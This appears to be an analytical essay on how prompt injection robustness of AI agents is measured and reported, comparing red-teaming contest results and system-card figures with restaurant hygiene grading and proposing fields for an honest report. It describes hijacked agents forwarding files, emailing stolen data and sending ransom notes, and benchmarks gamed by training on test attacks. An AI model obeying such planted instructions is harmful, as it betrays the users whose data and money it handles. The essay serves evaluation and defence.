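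Most attacks had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. If the agent took the harmful action but told the user about it, the attack counted as a failure.

This rule lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in roughly 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second check, which gives its 8.5% rate. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% passed the second check, so its 0.5% rate means it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The 2% is the more useful figure for an agent that moves money, because a user who learns of the attack may not be able to reverse a bank transfer.

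### What 0.5% per attempt leaves out

Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a rate of 0.5% means about 60 successes. They were spread over 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, or 35%. The 0.5% measures how often a typical contestant's attempt worked, while the 35% measures the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did.

The success rate per attempt also depends on who is attacking. Suppose an expert succeeds ten times in 100 attempts, and beginners make another 1,900 attempts that all fail. The rate drops from 10% to 0.5%, but the expert is as dangerous as before. Skill was also very uneven in the real contest, where one person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so all 63 counted.

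Many of the failed attempts were probably early versions of attacks. Contestants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only a quarter of their attempts. Across all models, 3.2% of all attempts, submitted or not, succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. A contest that counts every attempt could therefore report a much lower success rate for the same model than one that counts only submissions.

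The ranking of the models is more reliable than the attack success rates. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear link to the success rate. Anthropic proposed the contest and its models did best, but contestants saw each model under a random false name, so they couldn't have deliberately gone easier on Claude.

### Why attacks on the strongest model worked on the others

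After the contest, the team reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Of the 44 that had originally worked on Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Few attacks that had originally worked on other models worked on Opus 4.5. None of those from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, did, though 25% to 64% of them worked on other vulnerable models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simple attacks work on weak models but fail on stronger models trained to resist them. An attack that succeeds despite that training may exploit something all the models share, such as the way they learn to follow instructions.

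That is plausible, but the 44 attacks also come from the minority of scenarios in which Opus 4.5 failed. If those scenarios were easier for attackers, almost any attack that succeeded in them would do well on other models. Contestants could also develop an attack on a weak model and then try it on a strong one, so some of the 44 may have worked on a weaker model first. Comparing attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario would at least control for differences in scenario difficulty.

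The result matters to anyone who builds a fixed attack suite, because attacks that beat weak models may make a strong model look perfect. Gray Swan has publicly released 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model in the contest, meaning every model whose developer keeps its parameters private. Publishing only these is a sensible way to limit misuse, but a grader who ran them against those closed models would get an attack success rate close to zero, because the organisers had picked attacks that failed on them.

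A successful attack doesn't work every time. When the team reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The contest ran each attack only once per model, so some attacks that failed would have succeeded on a second try.

### What the rules allowed

Each scenario fixed where contestants could put their attack text, so the contest didn't test whether an agent that resisted instructions in an email would obey the same words in a tool description. Contestants also had only one turn, whereas an attacker outside the contest might plant a second message after seeing how the agent responded to the first, or work towards the goal over several exchanges.

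Other rules helped the contestants. They saw the whole conversation before they wrote anything, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters that normally protect their models.

The rates are results for these contestants and these 41 locations, and Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling them an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn. The generous rules probably raised the rates above what most criminals would achieve, but the fixed location and the concealment rule lowered them, and more skilled attackers could have achieved higher ones.

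*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported in October that the new version offered $300,000 in prizes, up from $40,000 for the earlier one. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, success rates per attempt in a late-November contest ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The range resembles the earlier one, but models may still have improved, since the attackers had changed too. Gray Swan's contests also collect jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden help from a model, so these rates may not be for prompt injection alone.

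### Nine rates for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in several other ways. It published the browser results from the model's launch in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, and later results in the *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The figures for coding and computer use (operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard) are for extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

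| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | How successes count | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan contest | Per attempt | Off | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan contest | Per scenario, about 12,000 attempts in all | Off | 35% |
| Coding | Per goal, 200 attempts | Off | 10.0% |
| Coding | Per goal, 200 attempts | On | 7.5% |
| Computer use, older attacker | Per goal, 200 attempts | Off | 0% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Per goal, 200 attempts | Off | 78.6% |
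| Browser, at launch | Per attack the model saw | Off | 8.0% |
| Browser, at launch | Per attack the model saw | On | 1.4% |
| Browser, February 2026 | Per attack the model saw | On | 0.21% |

Every figure in the table can be correct. The two computer-use rates differ because Anthropic and Gray Swan replaced the attacking program. The older program had stopped finding successful attacks when extended thinking was on, so it could no longer show whether a new model was better. The last two browser rates apparently describe the same model with the same safeguards, but between the two tests Anthropic added new websites and cut the attacker's attempts per scenario from 100 to ten.

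Corrections to a test can also change the attack success rate. When Opus 4.5 came out, The Decoder reported that 63% of attacks on it succeeded within 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. In February, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% at 100 attempts on what seems to be the same benchmark. It said that it and Gray Swan had corrected grading errors, and that it no longer included attacks by the user. Comparing the old 63% with a new model's regraded result would show a large improvement, but much of it would come from the scoring changes.

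### Claude Opus 4.6: 0% in coding, 78.6% on a screen

Anthropic attacked Opus 4.6 with Shade, a program from Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it goes. In the coding test, Shade achieved none of its goals, even after 200 attempts, with or without safeguards. In the computer-use test, it achieved 78.6% of its goals without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

VentureBeat described this as moving "that same attack" from coding to a graphical interface. Anthropic doesn't say the attacks were the same, and it used the stronger version of Shade for the computer-use figures. Against the older version, with extended thinking on, Opus 4.6 scored 0% in computer use, as it did in coding. So the gap could come from the interface, the stronger attacker or both. The experiment by Sakib and colleagues, which moved identical text between two channels, is much better evidence that the channel matters.

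The computer-use test was also small. Every success rate Anthropic gives for 200 attempts is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests the test had 14 goals. If so, the attacker reached 11 without safeguards and eight with them. The safeguards reduced success proportionally more when the attacker had only one attempt, from 17.8% to 9.7%.

Anthropic points out that the agent always came across the planted text in this test and that the attacker was tuned specifically against Claude, so real success rates would probably be lower. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who has one chance to plant text on a busy website, but it is less reassuring when the attacker can buy a copy of the agent and practise on it.

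In the browser, Opus 4.6 did far better. Anthropic's own adaptive attacker had ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. These are the results with standard thinking:

| Safeguards | Scenarios with a successful attack | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 2.83% |
| Those released with Opus 4.5 | 1 | 0.26% |
| Updated | 3 | 0.77% |

The updated safeguards let slightly more attacks through than the old ones, though a difference of two scenarios could easily be chance. Anthropic adopted them because they were faster and produced one-fifteenth as many false alarms in ordinary use. The change probably made sense, since people may switch off a browser assistant's protection if it keeps interrupting them, but it would have lowered a grade based only on attack success.

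One problem with the INFUSE results was that a model could look secure because it never reached the page with the planted text. Anthropic avoids this by counting only planted text that the model saw.

### OpenAI's 99.79% and Gray Swan's 8.5%

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two main results for prompt injection. On OpenAI's own test, the model resisted attacks 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test from Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%. Both results show a large improvement, but the remaining risk looks much smaller on the first test than on the second.

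The number of attempts explains part of the gap. The 99.79% is an average over single queries, so an attack succeeds 0.21% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The rest of the gap may be because Gray Swan's attacks had already worked against other models.

OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced in July. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so GPT-6 Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's particular patterns of attack. For its tests of known jailbreaks, OpenAI took half the prompts from a different attacker that it hadn't used in training. It doesn't describe a similar check for prompt injection.

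Gray Swan's 8.5% has a different weakness. It comes from a fixed suite of 1,810 attacks stored from contests earlier in the year. "Within 15 attempts" therefore means within 15 attacks that someone had already written, not 15 tries by a persistent attacker who learns from failure. Anthropic warns in its own system card that tests like this can give "a false sense of security".

The developers may also have seen some of the attacks. After the contest, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, to help make its models more robust. If a developer trained on those attacks and the benchmark later reused them, its next model would do better on the benchmark than against new attacks. There is no evidence that this happened, but a developer could settle the question by saying whether it excluded the test attacks from training.

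A live test avoids both problems because the attackers respond to the current model. One of Anthropic's later cards has a section on a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

### Opus 5 and "may have solved"

Claude Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

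The headline isn't false, since it qualifies the claim with "may" and "browser-based", and the article includes the 2.0%. But a reader could easily take it to mean that web pages no longer threaten AI agents, when the zero applies to one set of scenarios that Anthropic chose.

A test with no failures is only slightly stronger evidence of security than a test with one. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, failed in one of 148 browser scenarios when tested without safeguards. If Opus 5 had the same failure rate and its test were equally hard, it would still get through all 129 of its scenarios without a failure about 42% of the time. The evidence for the two models is therefore almost the same, and neither result is enough to say that the problem is solved.

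Still, models have become more resistant to attack. In the harder computer-use test, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February, compared with only 0.43% against Mythos Preview.

A zero attack success rate can also mean that the test has become too easy. PromptArmor, a security company, says in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only known one on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial reason to say this. But if it is right, a buyer who consulted any other known benchmark would have seen a perfect score for a model that attackers can beat.

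### Comparing the newer models

The figures for newer models come from different tests. The Gemini 4 Argon result is the one from Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

| Model | Where the text was | Attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Web pages | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Several channels | Gray Swan's test | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
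| GPT-6 Astra | Third-party content | GPT-Red | Average per query | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Several channels | Gray Swan's stored attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tool output | Team of AI agents | 150 queries | Off | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tool output | Team of AI agents | Full budget | Off | 34% |

Gemini 4 Argon's test combined adaptive attackers with no safeguards and mostly harmless goals, so this table does not show that it is the weakest of the three.

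Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra are easier to compare because both have results from a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts. The results, 2.0% for Opus 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, suggest that Opus 5 is more resistant. But the comparison is fair only if both models faced the same attacks with similar safeguards. Gray Swan now has a version 2.0 of its prompt injection benchmark, so two results under the same name may come from different tests.

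These figures don't give separate rates for tool descriptions, skill files or memory. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is also an average across coding, tool-use and computer-use scenarios. The model could have the same modest weakness in all of them, or it could almost always fail in one scenario out of twelve.

### The model tested and the product on sale

Even a precise figure for a model may not describe the product that someone buys. Anthropic turns its safeguards on by default in many of its own products, but a company that builds an agent on the same model may have to add its own, so the figures without safeguards are a better guide for that company.

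An agent's security also depends on its settings. In Gray Swan's 100-attempt test, 14.8% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 with standard thinking and 21.7% with extended thinking. Earlier Claude models had been more resistant with extended thinking, and Anthropic couldn't explain why Opus 4.6 wasn't. In Anthropic's computer-use test, extended thinking did make the model more resistant. A customer who turns on extended thinking to get better answers can't assume that it also makes the agent safer.

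A product may also use a different model from the one in the headlines. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT in October, paying users got GPT-6 Sol and free users got GPT-6 Luna. A Chinese news report by 鲍, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives their resistance to prompt injection in OpenAI's tests as 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, compared with 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores differ by only a few percentage points, but if the tests were the same, attacks succeeded about 14 times as often on Sol as on Astra, and 20 times as often on Luna.

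Models also change quickly. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A buyer who relied on the Astra card's September figures in December might be using a model those figures don't cover.

Sometimes one product uses two models. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and applied the results "by extension" to Claude Fable 5.

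It reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. But *Indirect Prompt Injection in Claude Code with (Fable-5) Opus-4.8* (veganmosfet, July 2026) found that when a user has chosen Fable 5 and its safety filters block a request, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically passes the request to Opus 4.8. For those requests, the relevant figure is Opus 4.8's rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts.

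If a share *h* of the requests that contain hostile text goes to the second model, the product's attack success rate is

product rate = (1 − *h*) · first model's rate + *h* · second model's rate

If the first model's rate is 1% and the second's is 5.5%, the product's rate is 1.45% when a tenth of those requests go to the second model and 3.25% when half do. A tester can avoid estimating *h* by attacking Claude Code itself, with the handover switched on, and recording which model answered each time.

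## When a short grade informs and when it misleads

A security specialist can compare agents by channel, attacker and number of attempts. Many companies that buy an agent have nobody who can do this, and without a grade they may choose by price or the maker's reputation. Even an imperfect grade helps them if it is a better guide to security than those two.

Reputation is an especially poor guide to how well an agent resists prompt injection. A hijacked agent can forward a file without its owner noticing, so an insecure agent may keep a good reputation for a long time, whereas a shop that sells spoiled fish soon gets a bad one.

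Restaurant customers have a similar problem, because they can see the menu and the prices but not the kitchen. Many health departments therefore give restaurants letter grades for hygiene, and researchers have studied those grades more closely than any security grade.

### What grade cards changed in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors began leaving a card after each inspection, with an A for 90 to 100 points, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. The county had scored restaurants for years but hadn't required them to display the results.

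Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 of the county's restaurants from 1996 to 1998 using inspection records and sales tax data. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Where display was compulsory, the cards raised revenue by 5.7% at A-graded restaurants and 0.7% at B-graded ones, and lowered it by 1% at C-graded ones. The average A-graded restaurant gained nearly $15,000 a year in revenue.

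This is the best evidence for short grades. Customers already cared about hygiene but couldn't act on it until they had a letter grade. In an article for Choices, the two economists add that reputation had been a weak incentive, especially in places with many tourists, who rarely come back. Only a quarter of the restaurants had A-grade hygiene before the cards. People also respond to short summaries online. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp and the City of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A warning message cut them by a further 9%.

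Some cities in Los Angeles County let restaurants decide whether to display their grade cards. In those cities, Jin and Leslie found no significant difference in revenue between restaurants with different grades. They suspect that diners who saw no card assumed the inspector hadn't visited yet. A vendor that doesn't disclose its agent's bad grade could benefit from the same assumption.

### Did the kitchens get cleaner?

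Compulsory grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. But scores began to cluster at exactly 90, the minimum for an A, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. The Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time.

Inspectors couldn't adjust hospital admissions, so Jin and Leslie looked at admissions for illnesses that people nearly always catch from food. They compared these with admissions in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive illnesses, and estimated that compulsory cards had cut foodborne illness admissions by 20%. Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) later put the fall at 13.1%.

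The finding became a standard argument for grades, and nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted them. But the fall in admissions probably had another cause. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data back to 1983 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grade cards were introduced. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the region. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

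Ho and colleagues then ran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. The analysis produced about the same "effect" there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles had still fallen markedly compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In the title of their response, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked whether grading in Los Angeles could have immediately cut illness by 20% across all of Southern California. The outbreak is the simpler explanation, particularly since the illness rate fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles, which had the cards.

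The cards may still have prevented some illness. When Ho and colleagues used the rest of Southern California for comparison and corrected the statistical model, they estimated that compulsory cards had zero effect on admissions, with a margin of error from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 22%. They didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. So there is good evidence that the cards changed where people ate and how restaurants scored, but little evidence either way on whether fewer people fell ill.

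### Too many As in San Diego, too much chance in New York

Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, had already studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten other places. Of San Diego's 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and the rest had an A. While 703 restaurants scored 90, only two scored 89.

An A that nearly everyone gets gives a customer almost no information. Suppose 5% of San Diego's restaurants were dangerous. Even if all eight restaurants with Bs were dangerous, an A would lower a diner's estimate of the danger only from 5% to 4.9%. Passing a fixed attack suite is similarly uninformative when every leading model passes it.

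The scores behind San Diego's letter grades contained information that could help diners but that the letters left out. A restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of doing so again at the next inspection, compared with 47% for one that had scored lower.

New York's grades did vary, but a restaurant's score explained less than 2% of the variation in its next one, compared with about a quarter in San Diego. One falafel shop went from 59 violation points to 5 on reinspection, and then to 16. Differences between inspectors may explain much of this. Before the city introduced letter grades, an audit found that some inspectors gave an average of 15 points and others 50, although the city supposedly assigned them at random. Ho suggests that New York's complicated scoring rules made consistent scoring harder.

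New York also gave restaurants that missed an A a second inspection. About 39% got an A the first time. Among those that scored in the B range, 38% got an A the second time, which the city presented as improvement. Ho points out that chance alone could produce this. If every inspection gave a 39% chance of an A, then

1 − (1 − 0.39)² = 63%

of restaurants would have one after two inspections without cleaning anything. The city announced a figure of 69% after the first year. A vendor that can pay for several tests of its agent and publish the best result has the same advantage.

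### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. For example, Leslie warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that if health insurers were graded, they might change their behaviour to get the best grade even if the criteria weren't the right ones for them.

A better grade can still reflect real progress, so it helps to split the change in two:

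improvement on the test = real improvement + improvement on the test alone

Suppose 40% of the attacks in a fixed test suite succeed against an agent, as do 40% of similar attacks its developer has never seen. After the developer trains the agent on the suite, 2% of the suite's attacks succeed and 25% of the unseen ones do. The test shows an improvement of 38 percentage points, but only 15 of those points carry over to unseen attacks, and the other 23 come from learning the suite. Someone who sees only the grade can't tell how much of the improvement carries over.

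Measuring how much of a better grade reflects real improvement takes evidence from outside the test. Jin and Leslie used hospital records to do this for restaurant hygiene grades. For an agent, the equivalent is to try new attacks that are about as difficult as those in the test. Adaptive attacks are usually stronger as well as new, so some of the gap between their success rate and that of a fixed suite comes from the extra strength.

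Improving a server's SSL Labs grade usually improves its security too. An administrator who switches off an obsolete protocol to get an A, for example, has removed a weakness. But the retailer that switched off services for ten minutes during each compliance scan improved only its scan results. Training an agent on known attacks might improve its security or only its grade, because the agent may learn to ignore planted instructions in general or only to recognise the phrasings used in training.

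Grading can also distort the grader's work. Ho found that settling grades in New York took inspectors' time away from the restaurants with the greatest health hazards.

### The cases side by side

The schemes differ in ways that their letters and badges don't show. In the table, a top result means the best grade, a pass or a very low attack success rate.

| Scheme | What the testers inspect | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | Does the subject know the tests? | When the result goes out of date | What a top result leaves unsaid |
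|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL Labs | A server's encryption settings | Qualys | Qualys | Yes | When the settings or known flaws change | Whether the rest of the site is secure |
| Website security seals | Web pages, for known flaws | The seal company | The site's owner | Partly, and it can recognise the scanner | When the site changes | Flaws the scanner can't find |
| SOC 2 Type II | A company's controls | The company and its auditor | The company | Yes | After the period covered | What lies outside the scope |
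| Vendor security ratings | Signs visible from the internet | The rating firm | Mostly customers, insurers and investors | In outline | Within days | Internal security and suppliers |
| RiskRubric's second version | Behaviour under attack | The Cloud Security Alliance and its partners | Unclear, though one partner sells assessments | The method, if not each attack | When the model, tools or attacks change | Which channels nobody tested |
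| PointGuard's grades | An MCP server's code, upkeep and popularity | PointGuard AI | PointGuard AI, which sells a gateway | The main inputs | When the code or descriptions change | Whether a tool description is hostile |
| AIRQ | An agent's design and its vendor's claims | Adversa AI | Adversa AI, which sells security testing | Yes | When the product or its settings change | Whether the defences work |
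| Developers' system cards | A model's behaviour under attack | The developer, often with Gray Swan | The developer | Often | With the next model or safeguard | Whether a product has the same protection |
| Restaurant grades | A kitchen during one visit | The health department | In San Diego, restaurants through permit fees | Yes | Possibly the next day | What happens between visits |

San Diego County's restaurants fund their inspectors but can't opt out of being graded. This avoids the adverse selection that undermined some trust seals, which less trustworthy businesses were more likely to seek, but the inspectors still gave nearly every restaurant an A.

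Publishing the tests also carries less risk in restaurant inspection than in agent security. A restaurant owner can use the list to find and fix a faulty refrigerator, and salmonella doesn't change in response to it. But an attacker who knows which channels a grader tests can choose one it doesn't.

### Five conditions for an informative letter

A reader can trust an A as evidence about the next attack only if the test measured resistance correctly and covered the ways to break in. The attacker must also be unable to find another way easily, the tested product must be the one the reader is using, and nothing important can have changed since the test.

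A short grade informs when testers can inspect the property and two competent testers would get much the same result. SSL Labs comes close, because a server either accepts a cipher or doesn't. Results from agent tests vary more, like those of New York's inspections, as the nine rates for Claude Opus 4.5 show. Testers can reduce the variation by fixing the attacker, the number of attempts and the rules for judging, but the grade then applies only under those conditions.

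A short grade is more informative when testers can list the possible weaknesses, as they can for encryption options. For an agent, testers can list the channels fairly well but not every sentence an attacker might send through them, so even the attack success rate for the worst channel covers only the attacks someone tried.

**Attackers can't easily move outside the list.** An incomplete list can be good enough if everything missing from it is hard to find. Discovering a new flaw in encryption software usually takes expert work, although Heartbleed shows how much damage one omission can do. Rewording an attack on an agent is much easier, as the search by Nasr and colleagues showed, and an attacker may be able to move the same text to another channel without rewording it.

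Agents meet this condition better where ordinary program code limits what they can do. If an assistant has no tool for sending anything outside the company, a prompt cannot give it one. A tester can check such a limit much as SSL Labs checks a cipher. A letter grade for an agent's permissions could therefore be more trustworthy than one for its resistance to persuasion, but averaging the two into a single grade loses this advantage.

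**A short grade is informative when it covers the system in use.** SSL Labs, for example, tests the live server that visitors connect to. An agent's grade may cover only the underlying model, or may include safeguards that the customer hasn't switched on. Even a grade for the right product may not cover the system in use, as Claude Code's handover between models shows.

**A grade can go out of date.** In the Los Angeles Times' *The ABCs of restaurant grades*, food safety expert Margaret Binkley says "a two-hour inspection is only going to be a very small snapshot". Ho found that scored restaurant inspections were an average of 184 days apart in San Diego and 151 in New York. An SSL Labs grade can go out of date just as easily, but anyone can rerun the test. Few buyers can rerun a grader's attacks on an agent, so they depend on the grader to withdraw an outdated grade. If the grader waited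 six months between tests, as San Diego's inspectors did on average, the developer might replace the model twice in that time, and attackers would have six months to improve even if the model stayed the same.

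## What an honest report of agent robustness should contain

A letter grade leaves out the attack channel, the attacker, the number of attempts and the test date, but a grader can publish all of these on one page beside the grade. Buyers can then work out which conclusions the grade supports.

Existing guidance covers parts of such a page. The nearest thing to a template is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that includes CAISI. It lists the fields that a public description of an AI model should have. The July draft is voluntary and covers only the model, not the filters around it. Results under attack are optional, so a developer could follow the template and publish nothing about prompt injection.

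Other guidance is narrower or more general. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft that covers only how to run automated benchmarks and report their results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves red-teaming out of its best-practice document and refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents. The Frontier Model Forum explains why permissions and safeguards matter but doesn't list what to report.

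### Eleven fields and the errors they prevent

In the table, "new" means that none of this guidance asks for the field, although some developers and researchers already report it.

| Field | Error it prevents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact product, version and permissions | Applying a result to a different product, or to one with wider access | Amironesei and Dunietz for the model's version; the rest is new |
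| Channels tested and not tested | Assuming that an untested channel is safe | New, prompted by the results of Sakib and colleagues |
| The attacker's knowledge, skill, time and budget | Mistaking a weak attacker for a strong agent | Amironesei and Dunietz for outside testers' access, as an option; the rest is new |
| Fixed and adaptive results, separately | Letting old attacks that fail hide new ones that work | CAISI for adaptive attacks; the separation is new |
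| Success by number of attempts | Ignoring attackers who keep trying | CAISI |
| Results by harm as well as on average | Counting a nuisance and a theft as equal | CAISI |
| Results with and without safeguards | Expecting protection that the buyer doesn't have | New |
| Useful work lost and false alarms | Rewarding an agent for doing nothing | New |
| Counts and uncertainty | Mistaking luck for security | Amironesei and Dunietz, as an option |
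| Who tested and who paid | Overlooking a tester's reason to be lenient | Amironesei and Dunietz for the tester, as an option; who paid is new |
| Test date, expiry and events that force a retest | Relying on an outdated result | Amironesei and Dunietz for the timing; the rest is new |

### Permissions and channels

The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that forwards private messages to an attacker. The theft works only if the agent reads mail from strangers, can open the rest of the inbox and can send messages out. Limiting outgoing mail to approved addresses makes the theft much harder. A report should therefore give separate results for the agent with and without that limit.

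Many agents ask the user for approval before they do something risky. Testers who count every such request as a blocked attack are assuming a careful user, and testers who approve every request are assuming a careless one. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some people click through these requests without reading them, so testers should report which kind of user they assumed.

The list of untested channels is as important as the list of tested ones. RiskRubric's confidence index can rise when a new scanner repeats tests that other scanners already ran, but a list of untested channels gets shorter only when someone tests one of them. Leaving a channel out can also change which model looks safer. When Sakib and colleagues ranked their thirteen models by the rate on each model's worst channel instead of the rate for attacks through tool outputs, 15 of the 78 pairs of models changed order.

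### Describing the attacker

A report should state who attacked the agent and for how long, because an attack success rate of 0% could mean that a student tried casually for an afternoon or that a professional team tried for a month.

An honest report should state what the attacker could see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With full access, an attacker can inspect the model's internal calculations. At the next level, the attacker sees only the model's output and the scores it gives to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the finished output. Most people who attack a commercial agent have the lowest level of access, but anyone attacking an agent built on an open-weight model can have the highest.

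For decades, safe makers have had a good way to describe an attacker's skill, time and tools. UL 687, an American standard for burglary-resistant safes, rates a safe by how long it keeps out testers with specified tools. A TL-15 safe resists hand tools, drills and other portable electric tools for 15 minutes. A TL-30 safe resists those tools, plus power saws and cutting wheels, for 30 minutes. A TRTL-30 safe resists all of these and a cutting torch for 30 minutes. Only the time testers spend working on the safe counts.

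A shop owner with a TL-30 safe knows that it can still be opened, that the rating doesn't cover torches, and that guards should arrive within half an hour. The rating also specifies which sides were attacked in testing, with a plain TL-30 covering only the door and front and a TL-30x6 covering all six sides. A report on an agent could use the same form, for example "resisted two professional testers for five days through emails and attachments".

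Unlike a burglar, who has to work at the safe itself, where an alarm may interrupt, someone attacking an agent can often practise on a bought copy. If an agent resists attack for five days, that shows roughly how much work an attack takes, but it doesn't mean the owner would have five days to respond.

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, describe attackers in more detail. An evaluator who finds a way to break a product scores how hard the attack is on five factors. The total is the "attack potential" that the attack requires. These are the ends of each scale in version 3.1 of the evaluation manual:

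| Factor | Easiest for the attacker | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Skill | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information: 0 | Closely guarded secrets: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-built kinds: 9 |

A total below 10 means an attacker with only basic potential could succeed. Totals of 10 to 13 count as enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 as moderate, and 20 to 24 as high.

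Suppose a competent person without special expertise (3 points) needs two weeks (2) to find an attack that works on an agent. They use public information and an ordinary computer, and they practise on a copy they bought, so the other factors add no points. The total is 5, the lowest class. If the agent is private, the attacker might also need restricted information about its tools (3) and have difficulty getting access to it (10). The total would then be 18, which is classed as moderate, although the model inside could be the same.

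A report should give the five factors as well as the total, because the total doesn't show where the points came from. The private agent gets most of its 18 points from restricted access, which disappears if the company starts selling the agent. The skill score can also fall quickly once someone publishes a good attack program that a layman can run.

### Results that a buyer can use

Fixed attacks allow a rough comparison between products, since every product faces the same ones. Adaptive attacks show how a product holds up when an attacker tailors the attacks to it. Averaging the two sets of results gives a number that depends mainly on how many attacks of each kind the tester ran.

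A report can show attack success by number of attempts in just a few columns, such as one, ten and 100. CAISI's average attack success rate rose sharply over 25 attempts, so a single column would hide how much repeated attempts help an attacker.

CAISI's five attacker goals also show why a report should give separate results for each harm. In the most elaborate one, the agent had to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and send the user a ransom note. CAISI argues that a theft on that scale shouldn't be ignored even if its success rate is low. Across the 6,830 attacks by Sakib and colleagues, the differences between models depended more on the attacker's goal than on where the attack text was placed. A grader could combine the harms by giving each a weight, but a bank and a school would want different weights.

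Buyers need results with and without safeguards, as the case of Claude Opus 5 shows. According to The Decoder, its attack success rate in 129 browser scenarios was 0% only with Auto Mode, a setting in some Anthropic products that scans incoming text for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, the rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for another Anthropic model, Sonnet 5. A company building its own browser agent without that protection might choose Opus 5 because of the 0% result, even though Sonnet 5 did better without the protection.

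A report should also show how much each defense interferes with the agent's ordinary work. In Sakib and colleagues' test, the filter that stopped every attack also kept the agent from finishing most of its ordinary tasks. The report should list false alarms separately because even a small rate adds up. If a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.6% of harmless emails, someone who gets 100 a day will lose about three in a working week.

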